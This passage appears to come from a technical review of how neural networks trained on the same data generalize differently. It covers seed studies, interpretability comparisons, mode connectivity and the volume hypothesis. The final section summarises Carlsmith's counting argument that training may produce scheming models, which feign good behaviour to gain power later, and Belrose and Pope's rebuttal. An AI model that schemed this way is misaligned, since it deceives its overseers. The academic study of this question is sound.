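The bracket experiments varied the network and kept the data fixed. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, did the reverse. Their transformers learned to turn statements into questions, which a model can do by either of two rules. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English, moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both rules give the same question for "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", and all the questions in the training data were ambiguous in this way. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and the hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

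The training data also contained a second task, in which the model repeated a statement. Qin and colleagues changed only these statements and trained 50 models with different seeds on each version. Every model formed familiar questions perfectly. When no copied statement had a clause between the subject and its verb, as the second unicorn sentence does, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all of them had one, most models learned it. The copied statements influenced which rule the models learned, even though they never showed how to turn such a sentence into a question. Qin and colleagues think that a model needs some representation of sentence structure to predict these statements well, and then uses it for questions too.

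When training mixed both kinds of statement, many runs did not settle on a rule. Their accuracy on familiar questions stayed perfect while their accuracy on new ones swung up and down. Qin and colleagues measured these swings by testing each model every 2,000 steps and averaging the size of the changes. If accuracy went from 10 percent to 80, back to 20 and up to 90, the average change would be 67 points. Runs with little variation ended near 0 or 100 percent, which means the models had learned to follow one rule or the other. In an unstable run, the rule the developer gets depends on when training stops, and accuracy on familiar questions gives no basis for choosing when to stop.

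Small changes in the mixture of copied statements changed how models generalized. When all the statements were of the kind that favors the hierarchical rule, replacing 1 percent of them with simpler ones made models much less likely to learn that rule. When 99 percent were simple, models consistently learned the linear rule, but when all of them were simple, models followed neither rule and scored about 25 percent on new questions, roughly what guessing would give.

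Qin and colleagues trace this last result to a lack of variety. They varied the number of distinct sentence structures among the copied statements while keeping the number of statements at 50,000. With fewer than five structures, training was stable, but the models had memorized patterns, applying the hierarchical rule to structures like those they had seen and guessing on the others. With 5 to 20 structures, many runs oscillated. With 50 or more, runs reliably settled on the hierarchical rule. Variety also made runs settle on the linear rule when the data favored it, so it makes behavior more consistent but not more likely to be what the developers intended.

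Li and colleagues applied their attention method to 79 models trained on this task, looking for heads that focus on the main auxiliary just before the model produces the question. Of the models with such a head, 76 percent generalized hierarchically, which is modestly higher than the rate of about two-thirds that the reported figures imply for all 79 models. Switching off the attention pattern of these heads changed the models' behavior on new questions by less than one percentage point on average.

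In both tasks, retraining produced a small number of discrete rules, along with many models that followed a rule loosely or switched between two. The number may be small partly because the researchers designed the tasks around two rules and chose test inputs to separate them. Photographs have many more features that a model could combine. The results also show a danger in averaging over seeds, which treats the differences between runs as noise, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. If half the runs score 0 and half score 100, the average is 50, but no run scores near it.

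### When retrained models fail alike

Large differences between seeds are not universal. In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) assembled ten datasets with realistic changes between training and use, such as new hospitals, new camera traps and later satellite images. Accuracy or a similar score fell on all ten, but usually by similar amounts across repeated runs. Excluding two datasets, they reported an average standard deviation across runs of 2.6 percentage points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data.

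| Dataset | Score, familiar data | Score, shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps | 47.0 (1.4) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Tumors in tissue slides | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Land use in satellite images | 48.6 (0.9) | 32.3 (1.3) |
| Code completion | 75.4 (0.4) | 67.9 (0.1) |
| Toxic comments | 92.2 (0.1) | 56.0 (3.6) |

Standard deviations are in parentheses. The two datasets left out are the toxic comments and a set of product reviews. The standard deviation for the reviews rose from 0.1 to 0.8. In both datasets, the shifted score covers only a small part of the data, such as comments that mention one demographic group, and Koh and colleagues note that scores on small groups naturally vary more.

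They suggest two reasons why the spread was similar on the other datasets. Each dataset has training data from several sources, such as different hospitals, which may rule out strategies that work in only one of them. They also chose when to stop training by checking the model on a separate set of shifted data. Both steps supply information that the usual setup leaves out, so the result doesn't contradict the experiments on ImageNet or brackets. It suggests that a developer can reduce the variation by collecting more varied data.

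The comparison has weaknesses as a test of underspecification. Some datasets had only about three runs, too few to estimate a standard deviation well. The tumor classifiers already differed by several points on familiar data, so they were not equally good models. Two models can also have the same accuracy on shifted data while making different errors.

A small spread also doesn't show that models generalize as intended. The camera-trap models all lost about 16 points at new sites. Perhaps no near-optimal model does well there, or perhaps some do but training always arrives at one that doesn't. Retraining with new seeds can't distinguish these explanations, because it gives the same result in both cases.

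### Seed studies of language models

Retraining large models is expensive, and *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) notes that comparisons of several fine-tuned copies are rare. The closest match to the ImageNet experiment is a speech recognition study, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026). Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy fine-tuned a speech model containing a 2-billion-parameter language model six times, each with a different seed, on 460 hours of audiobook recordings. On new audiobook recordings, the share of words that the six copies got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, it differed by up to 8.57 points. The copy with the fewest errors on audiobooks made the most on Common Voice.

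All six copies started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed could affect only the data order and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. Turning dropout off left 78 percent of the variation in the main measure of fairness between ethnic groups. The data order is probably the main cause, though small differences in how the hardware adds numbers could also contribute. In three copies of an 8-billion-parameter version, the ranges were 0.06 and 2.66 points. The smaller range on Common Voice may reflect the larger model, but three runs also tend to cover a smaller range than six.

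When Ginjala and colleagues then used 960 hours of recordings, including more difficult speech, the seed mattered more than the degree of audio compression in only 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. This fits Koh and colleagues' explanation of their own results. The variety of the recordings may matter more than their quantity, since going from 100 to 460 hours of clear audiobook speech had increased the variation between seeds. An experiment to separate the effects of variety and quantity was inconclusive.

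Studies of pretraining find that average scores vary little between random seeds, but individual answers vary more. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 small language models in five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy on standard multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, except for two runs of the largest model that had sudden jumps in loss. Agreement on individual answers was about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For questions with four equally common answers, this would mean that two runs choose the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Small models get many of these questions wrong, so much of the disagreement may come from guessing rather than from different strategies.

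*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of different copies of models from the same family. The copies grew more alike while they were learning how common each word is, then diverged sharply when they began to use context. After that, copies of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. The copies continued to disagree on rare words. Their average loss improved throughout, so it did not reveal the divergence.

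Larger models may also acquire a skill more consistently. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomized its last attention layer and output layer, and trained 80 copies on news text mixed with 10 percent multiple-choice questions. Some copies scored near zero because they failed to answer in the required format, while the rest scored at least 25 percent, the level of random guessing. All 80 copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. The smaller model also became consistent when more than 20 percent of the training data were questions. Because the copies were not first shown to score equally on a familiar test, the experiment is more about whether training teaches a skill at all than about which of several equally good strategies it selects.

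All of these models are much smaller than current commercial systems. The largest set of pretraining runs that van der Wal and colleagues list has ten models with 7 billion parameters each, and its intermediate versions are not public. Researchers have therefore largely not tested whether scale also reduces variation on inputs unlike the training data. The speech study gives reason not to infer this from scores on familiar tests.

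### Strategies that retraining misses

If training produces a strategy with probability p, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a strategy arises in one run out of five, on average, three runs will all miss it about half the time. If it arises in one run out of a hundred, fifty runs will all miss it about 60 percent of the time. Changing the network's depth or weight decay widens the search, but only to models that the new settings make likely.

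Training may never produce the other members of the near-optimal set. Apicella and colleagues call the near-optimal models that a particular training procedure actually reaches the "empirical Rashomon set." For the bracket task, Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that processes a string one symbol at a time. None of them learned the equal-count rule, and every one rejected more than 60 percent of the new strings. Yet the equal-count rule is simpler than the nesting rule and fits the training data just as well. The nesting rule includes a check that the final counts are equal, so a network able to apply it in full should also be able to apply the equal-count rule by leaving out the other check.

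This bias in the LSTM helps a developer who wants nesting, but it also means that a survey of trained LSTMs would not reveal that the equal-count rule was available. Suppression can change which models training is likely to reach, so a strategy that never appeared in earlier runs may become the easiest one left.

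## Inspecting internals: same behavior, different computation

Retraining experiments compare models by their outputs. Researchers can also compare the computations that produce those outputs, which is part of mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behavior. Equally accurate networks often differ internally, but not every difference affects how they generalize.

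### Wiring, algorithm and function

Two networks can differ at three levels. They can run the same algorithm with different wiring, such as the same neurons in a different order. They can run different algorithms that compute the same function, like two programs that find duplicates in a list, one by sorting it and the other by counting each item. Or they can compute different functions that agree on the training data, like the equal-count and nesting rules for brackets. Only the third difference directly changes how a network generalizes, because the first two leave every output the same.

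Differences in wiring and algorithm still matter when someone edits a network or applies what they learned from one network to another. For example, a network that computes u·v·x, where u and v are weights, returns x if u = v = 1 and also if u = 2 and v = 0.5. Setting u to 1 doesn't change the first network but halves the output of the second.

Networks that compute the same function with different weights can stop matching after further training. A small step of gradient descent changes the product u·v in proportion to u² + v², which is 2 for the equal weights and 4.25 for the unequal ones. One step on the same new example therefore changes the two networks' functions by different amounts.

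### Clocks and pizzas

The debate over whether networks learn different algorithms has centered on modular addition, in which a network receives two numbers, a and b, and outputs the remainder when a + b is divided by n. With n = 12, as on a clock face, 5 + 10 gives 3. Small networks learn to place the numbers on a circle, usually on several circles. On a circle of frequency f, the number a has the angle 2πfa/n.

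In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported two algorithms for this task. The "clock" adds the angles. With f = 1, the number 5 is at 150 degrees and 10 is at 300. These add up to 450 degrees, which is the same direction as 90, the position of 3. The "pizza" averages the two points instead. The average of points at angles α and β lies in the direction (α + β)/2, at a distance of cos((α − β)/2) from the center, with a negative value meaning the opposite direction. The points for 5 and 10 average to a point at 225 degrees, 0.26 from the center. The points for 0 and 3, which have the same sum, average to a point at 45 degrees, 0.71 from the center. Both averages lie on one line through the center, so the network can map that line to 3. However, numbers directly opposite each other on the circle average to the center whatever their sum, so a pizza network needs more than one circle.

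Transformers with fixed, uniform attention seemed to use the pizza algorithm, those with trainable attention seemed to use the clock, and some networks seemed to use both. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the two are instances of one abstract algorithm, which it calls the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only non-negative integer below 91 (7 × 13) that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The networks do something similar even when n is prime and has no such divisors. Each frequency gives high scores to candidates close to the right answer on its own circle, and only the right answer scores high on every circle.

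McCracken and colleagues model the output as a sum of scores, one from each frequency. Frequency f gives a candidate that is k away from the right answer a score of cos(2πfk/n). With n = 59 and f = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbor 0.99. Adding f = 20 raises the right answer to 2 and lowers the neighbor to 0.46. But the candidate three away now has 1.94, so the network needs more frequencies. They prove that a number proportional to the logarithm of n is enough. By their formula, five random frequencies for n = 59, or nine for n = 5,900, give at least a 90 percent chance that the right answer leads by more than a tenth of its score. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of n.

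In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) then examined a clock network and a pizza network released by Zhong and colleagues. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and recorded the inputs each group received for every pair of numbers. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99 percent of the variation in these inputs, which formed nearly the same disc, as the pizza account predicts. They conclude that the clock circuit "does not occur naturally in practice". In a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together, the inputs formed a torus in four dimensions.

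Whether these networks share an algorithm depends on how abstractly one describes it. McCracken and colleagues compare them to two programs that run the same search, one with a linked list and the other with a queue. Editing the networks would still require treating the disc and the torus differently. The dispute doesn't bear directly on generalization, because the task has only n² possible inputs (3,481 for n = 59), and any two networks that get all of them right compute the same function.

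### Attention heads across seeds

Nobody can list all the inputs to a language model, so researchers compare its parts on samples of text. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model, with 7 million to 124 million parameters. They trained 50 copies of each variant with different seeds, except for the largest models, which had five copies each. For each attention head, they found the head in the same layer of every other copy with the most similar attention weights over a set of prompts. They averaged this similarity across copies, so a head with an exact counterpart in every copy scores 1.

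In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, the average similarity was 1.0 in layer 1 and about 0.70 in layer 5. It rose again in the final layers. The dip in the middle was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. The 0.70 probably overstates how much the layer-5 heads have in common. Attention weights are never negative, so even unrelated heads have some similarity, and choosing the best of eight matches raises the score further.

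In later layers, removing the poorly matched heads tended to harm the model's predictions more than removing well-matched heads did, although the correlations were small and noisy. When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, heads in the deeper models became much more consistent across seeds. The models' prediction error hardly changed, so the usual test score would not have revealed the difference.

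The residual stream, the shared vector that each layer reads from and adds to, was more consistent across copies than the heads were. But Bali and colleagues measured the stream's consistency differently, using centered kernel alignment, which ignores rotations of the coordinates. Two copies can therefore score as similar even if they represent the same information along different directions.

### Rotated coordinates

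Rotating the residual stream's coordinates leaves a network's function unchanged if the weights that read from it and write to it rotate too. Suppose one model represents plural nouns along its first axis, and a second represents them along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A tool that reads only the first axis would pick up 60 percent of the signal in the second model, mixed with unrelated information.

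In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested how much of the difference between seeds is of this kind, using nine copies of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million parameters, and small bracket models with 104,448 parameters. McCann trained a sparse autoencoder, a dictionary of directions that rebuilds each activation from a few entries, on one copy of Pythia. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average activation. On the other copies, the dictionary scored between −2.11 and 0.75, depending on the layer. After a single rotation, fitted on one batch of text, it scored between 0.85 and 0.99.

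Steering vectors, which are added to a model's activations to change its behavior, did not transfer reliably either. Applied without rotation, vectors from one copy of Pythia changed the outputs of other copies 1.8 to 10 times as much as the outputs of the copy they came from. The fitted rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones, so there is no reason to expect a direction found in one copy to mean the same thing in another.

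The reconstruction scores are weaker evidence for shared features than they seem, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has 130,816 adjustable numbers. In the bracket models, the dictionary also scored 0.94 to 0.98 on random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, so a high score may mostly show that the rotation matched the overall spread of the data. A stricter test checks whether the same dictionary entries become active at the same points in a text. In Pythia, the average correlation on this test rose from 0.01–0.08 to 0.25–0.44 after rotation. In the bracket models, the effects of disabling corresponding parts in two copies correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69, even after McCann had aligned the copies' weights as closely as possible. A rotation explains much of the difference in activations but less of the difference in what individual parts do. McCann did not test models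 with 10 billion parameters or more.

A rotation also helps match vectors between models trained separately on different languages. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026), the share of vectors matched to the right counterpart rose from 0.2 to 88.7 percent after one rotation. More flexible maps rebuilt the other model's vectors with less error, so the relation is not purely a rotation. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) explains that the method needs paired examples and the same number of dimensions in both models.

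*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) surveys evidence that representations can be similar across starting weights, widths and architectures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that how similar they are depends on the test. Two networks can give inputs the same nearest neighbors but different distances between them. Rotating a network's internal coordinates preserves all distances, but a network can also stretch them, which changes the distances, and undo the stretch in its output layer. Shi and colleagues prove that in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses and rebuilds its input, the training procedure determines whether separate runs produce the same distances. Several of their predictions failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

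### Testing for a shared interpretation

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without knowing either algorithm. Comparing coordinates does not show this. Instead, they make variants of each network by changing parts that do not contribute to the behavior, then check whether two variants of the same network have more similar representations than variants of different networks. The score, called congruity, is 0 if variants of the same network are always more similar, and 1 if the representations don't indicate which network a variant came from.

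Sun and Toneva first applied the test to a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. All 600 networks were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the test also detects degrees of similarity.

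They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with earlier studies that traced the computation by hand and found that the families use different circuits (the sets of parts responsible for a behavior). But the families also differ in their training data, which could affect their representations for reasons unrelated to these circuits.

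The test depends on knowing which parts belong to the circuit, but methods for finding circuits are unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues in which one method returned substantially different circuits when rerun on the same data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that different sentence templates produce different circuits for the "John and Mary" task. Two researchers could therefore report different circuits for the same network, so finding different circuits in two networks is weak evidence that the networks differ.

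### Policies that agree for five jobs

Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, studied networks that they had verified behave identically. A simulated taxi had to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Gross and colleagues computed an optimal policy, which gives an action for every situation, and trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate it. A model checking program then worked out every situation each network could reach and the action it would take in each. Of the 100 networks, 82 behaved identically and always completed the five jobs.

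These 82 networks differed in how sensitive they were to small changes in each input. The taxi's fuel mattered more than its horizontal position for some networks and less for others. Gross and colleagues then gave five of the networks more jobs. The table shows each network's probability of completing all the jobs.

| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
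| B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| E | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

None of the five networks could complete nine jobs, although an optimal policy always completes ten. The networks had always computed different functions, but the check could not reveal this because it covered only situations that arise in the five-job task. The differences in sensitivity hinted at it, because sensitivity describes how a network responds to slightly different inputs, some of which may never arise during five jobs. But the experiment doesn't show that these differences predict which network will complete the most jobs.

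Together, the five networks still chose enough correct actions to complete the longer task. When Gross and colleagues allowed any action that at least one network chose, the model checker found a way to complete ten jobs every time. Finding it required an exact model of the new task, which developers usually lack.

### Paths between strategies

A developer whose network uses the wrong strategy may hope to fine-tune it to use a better one. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023) studied the weight space between networks that use different strategies. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the same kinds of change to the input, such as a new background, leave their loss unchanged.

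Lubana and colleagues added a small box to photographs from CIFAR-10, a ten-category dataset, and made the box's position indicate the category. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. The researchers found curved paths of low loss between the weights of the two kinds of network, but the straight line between the weights crossed a region of high loss, even after the neurons were reordered to match.

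The network that outputs u·v·x returns x both when its weights (u, v) are (2, 0.5) and when they are (0.5, 2). Halfway along the straight line between these settings, both weights are 1.25 and the output is about 1.56x. Along the curve u·v = 1, the output is always x. A barrier on the straight line therefore does not by itself prove that two networks use different strategies. Lubana and colleagues allow for such symmetries first. They conjecture that if there is still no straight path of low loss, the two networks must use different mechanisms.

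The converse, that networks with different mechanisms never have a straight path between them, is a pattern in their experiments, but it has exceptions. In the earlier example with two equal inputs, the line w1 + w2 = 1 connects the model that uses only x1 to the model that uses only x2, and the loss is zero everywhere on it. Lubana and colleagues suggest that a straight path requires mechanisms of similar complexity.

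This matters for fine-tuning because small steps tend to keep a network connected to its starting point by a straight low-loss path. In one experiment, Lubana and colleagues trained a network on images, 60 percent of which had a box. They then fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes, using either ordinary fine-tuning at a medium learning rate or their own method, connectivity-based fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy in percent.

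| Test images | Ordinary | Connectivity-based |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7 | 74.1 |
| Box in the right position | 98.4 | 71.5 |
| Box in a random position | 23.6 | 73.4 |
| Right box, unrelated photograph | 83.4 | 8.8 |

In the last row, the right answer is the category the box indicates. After ordinary fine-tuning, the network still followed the box whenever there was one. The new images contained no boxes, so training on them didn't correct this. A test on images without boxes would not have revealed the problem. A high learning rate made networks ignore the box, but Lubana and colleagues warn that it can also damage useful features from the original training.

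The paper's own method adds two terms to the loss. One creates a barrier of high loss on the straight line between the old weights and the new ones, which pushes the network toward a different mechanism. The other trains the network to ignore the box by making it represent images of the same category alike with and without one. Good results required both terms, so the method works only if the developer already knows the unwanted cue and has images with and without it. Even then, the network sometimes still depended on the box. When 90 percent of the training images in the 100-category dataset CIFAR-100 had boxes, the resulting network was 72.9 percent accurate with a box and 28.5 percent accurate without one.

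## Theory of which strategy training selects

A near-optimal set may contain many strategies even if training nearly always produces the same kind. For example, none of the LSTMs that Li and colleagues trained on brackets learned the equal-count rule, although that rule fit the data perfectly. If theory could predict which kind of strategy training favors, developers could worry less about the rest of the set. Theorists have looked for the source of this preference in the optimizer and the architecture. The optimizer is usually stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step on a random batch of examples. The architecture determines how many settings of the weights produce each function.

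### Why some functions take up more space

Under the volume hypothesis, training favors some strategies over others mainly because of the architecture. Parameter space has one dimension for each weight, so every possible network is a point in it. According to the hypothesis, training behaves roughly like drawing a point at random from the region where the loss is low, so it is more likely to produce strategies that fill more of that region.

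Suppose a network has 30 weights, each either on or off, which gives 2³⁰ possible settings. Function A requires particular values for 10 of the weights, and the other 20 make no difference, so 2²⁰ settings compute A, a share of 2⁻¹⁰. Function B requires particular values for 20 weights, so only 2¹⁰ settings compute it, a share of 2⁻²⁰. A randomly chosen setting is therefore 1,024 times more likely to compute A than B. If both functions fit the training data, the same ratio holds among the settings that fit. Together, 1,024 functions like B would be only as probable as A alone, so counting the functions that fit the data predicts little about which kind a random draw will produce.

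These shares also measure complexity, since each extra bit needed to specify a function halves its share. A takes 10 bits to specify and B takes 20. Simplicity bias is the tendency of functions with short descriptions to fill far more of parameter space than functions with long ones.

### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Real networks have too many settings to count, so Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, instead estimate the volume around one trained network. They start at its weights, choose a random direction, and find how far the weights can move before the outputs change by more than a small limit, usually 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. They repeat this in many directions and average the nth powers of the distances, because volume in n dimensions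 grows with the nth power of the radius.

The nth power makes the estimate difficult. With only 1,000 weights, a direction in which the network can move 1 percent further counts about 21,000 times as much. A few long directions can therefore account for most of the volume, and random sampling nearly always misses them. Scherlis and Belrose use gradient statistics that the Adam optimizer already records to find flatter directions, sample those more often, and then correct for the bias. They also count each point in proportion to how likely it is as a starting point for training, because some regions have infinite volume. A weight attached to a pixel that is always blank, for example, can take any value without changing the outputs.

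For Pythia-31M, a small language model, they estimate the chance of drawing a network that behaves like the trained one at 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million, or about 1.2 billion bits in the terms of the example above. They don't know how accurate such estimates are, so comparisons between networks are more informative.

Scherlis and Belrose trained one image classifier normally and "poisoned" another by adding a term to its loss that encouraged mistakes on a separate set of images. Both fit the training data, but the poisoned network did worse on new images and ended with a smaller volume. The volumes differed even on ordinary training images, where the two networks behaved alike, so volume can in principle reveal a difference in generalization that training scores don't show. But the poisoned network had the larger volume for much of training, until about step 30,000. Deliberate poisoning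 also creates an easy contrast, and the volumes of a cow detector and a grass detector, which both do well on familiar photographs, would probably differ less clearly.

The method measures one neighborhood, but the volume hypothesis concerns all the settings that produce a strategy. Scherlis and Belrose also think that a literal version of the hypothesis, in which training draws exactly in proportion to starting probability and fit, is probably false. If the loss curves four times as sharply in one direction as in another, an exact draw would spread at most twice as far along the flatter direction. Gradient descent shrinks the initial spread by e⁻ᵗ in the flatter direction and e⁻⁴ᵗ in the sharper one, so by time t = 2 the ratio of the two spreads is about 400. They find it more plausible that training selects among separate low-loss regions in proportion to their size, even though it distorts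 the distribution inside each region.

### Random draws compared with gradient descent

A more direct test is to draw weights at random until a network fits the data, then compare that network with one trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues, who named the volume hypothesis in 2022, found that the two kinds of network generalized similarly on very simple tasks. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) cites other evidence that training with SGD resembles drawing uniformly from the networks that fit the data.

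Later experiments gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, used at most 32 training examples and found that random networks did worse than networks trained by SGD. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *High-Entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, used larger datasets and a sampling method from physics, and found that typical low-loss networks generally did better than SGD-trained ones, especially when the networks were narrow.

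Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the conflict. They trained networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1 to classify handwritten digits (MNIST) or clothing (Fashion-MNIST). Guessing weights until a network fits hundreds of images would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm. It moves between networks by flipping a few weights at a time, and keeps a running estimate of how many networks have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is less likely to move to combinations with higher estimates. Once it visits all combinations about equally often, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

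The table gives results for the smallest of three architectures, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among networks that classify every training image correctly.

| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
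| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data increase. The accuracy gap between random networks and gradient descent shrinks with more data, which supports this, but part of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect because both methods approach 100 percent. On MNIST, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. The optimizer clearly still mattered at 600 images. Networks with two-valued weights may also differ from ordinary ones.

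In grokking, a network fits its training data long before it generalizes. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) found that gradient-based training can trap such networks in solutions that don't generalize, even though the solutions that do generalize fill more of the space (*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*).

### Volume or simplicity

Pakman and colleagues also argue against starting an explanation of generalization with volume. They call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a function generalizes well depends on new inputs and their correct answers, which the training set doesn't contain. Simplicity bias, by contrast, depends only on the architecture and on how the weights are drawn, so researchers can define it before choosing a task. If the function to be learned is simple, good generalization and a large volume both follow.

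Drawing weights until they fit the data shows why. If the correct function fills a share p of parameter space, finding it takes about 1/p draws on average. The procedure is therefore much like choosing from a list of 1/p candidates, so the number of examples needed to rule out the wrong ones grows with the logarithm of 1/p. In the earlier example, function B's share is 1,024 times smaller than function A's, but it would need only about twice as many examples.

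The largest region also need not contain the best networks. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) compared networks trained on different amounts of data. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits a small subset of them, and it generalizes far better than networks trained on the subset alone. But the region around it is much smaller, and training on the subset never found such a network. Adding training images shrank nearly all the regions, and the regions around networks that generalized worse shrank faster.

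More data helped in this case because the worse networks misclassified new images. If A and B agree on every example that the source can produce, more examples from it leave the ratio at 1,024 to 1. All of these experiments test generalization on new data from the same source as the training data. A grass detector does well on such data, so the results can't show whether training favors the intended strategy over a proxy that works equally well.

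### Counting goals

A well-known argument about AI goals also relies on counting. Many goals would lead a model to perform well in training, but few of them are intended, so training will probably produce a model with an unintended goal. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) analyzes a version about schemers, models that perform well in training as a way to gain power later. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model that isn't a schemer must value gold coins, something closely tied to them, or the reward itself. A schemer could value paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, because any of these could give it a reason to do well in training now. According to the strict counting argument, SGD will probably select a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

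Carlsmith doubts the last step, which treats each model as equally likely. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still eat at a Mexican restaurant. Even an enormous ratio might not matter. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for each other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the possibilities, 100 extra steps would overcome the difference. But something in training has to favor the model that isn't a schemer. If both models always get the same reward and the inductive bias is neutral between them, extra steps don't help.

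Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument, while calling it unprincipled and informal. In this version, there seem to be many ways for a model to become a schemer and still get high reward, so scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think training avoids it.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks overfit, meaning they fit the training examples but fail on new ones. Suppose a network learns to add two digits from 60 of the 100 possible pairs. There are 19 possible sums, so the other 40 pairs have 19⁴⁰ (about 10⁵¹) possible sets of answers, only one of which is entirely correct. If every function that fits the data were equally likely, the network would almost certainly fail on those pairs. In practice, networks do learn arithmetic rules that work on new problems. Belrose and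 Pope concluded that counting arguments give no evidence of scheming.

Defenders answered that we should count weight settings, or the programs that implement a function, rather than functions. This does remove the absurd prediction about overfitting. Suppose a network could memorize sums in a lookup table. Storing one of 19 answers takes about 4.25 bits, so a table of all 100 answers takes 425 bits and fills 2⁻⁴²⁵ of the space. About 2¹⁷⁰ such tables fit the 60 training answers, and together they fill 2⁻²⁵⁵. If the rule for addition takes 50 bits, it is 2²⁰⁵ times likelier than all those tables combined. The other 40 answers don't affect the total, since storing them takes 170 bits but there are 2¹⁷⁰ ways to choose them. The tables are less likely because they also have to store the 60 training answers, which the rule gets right without extra bits.

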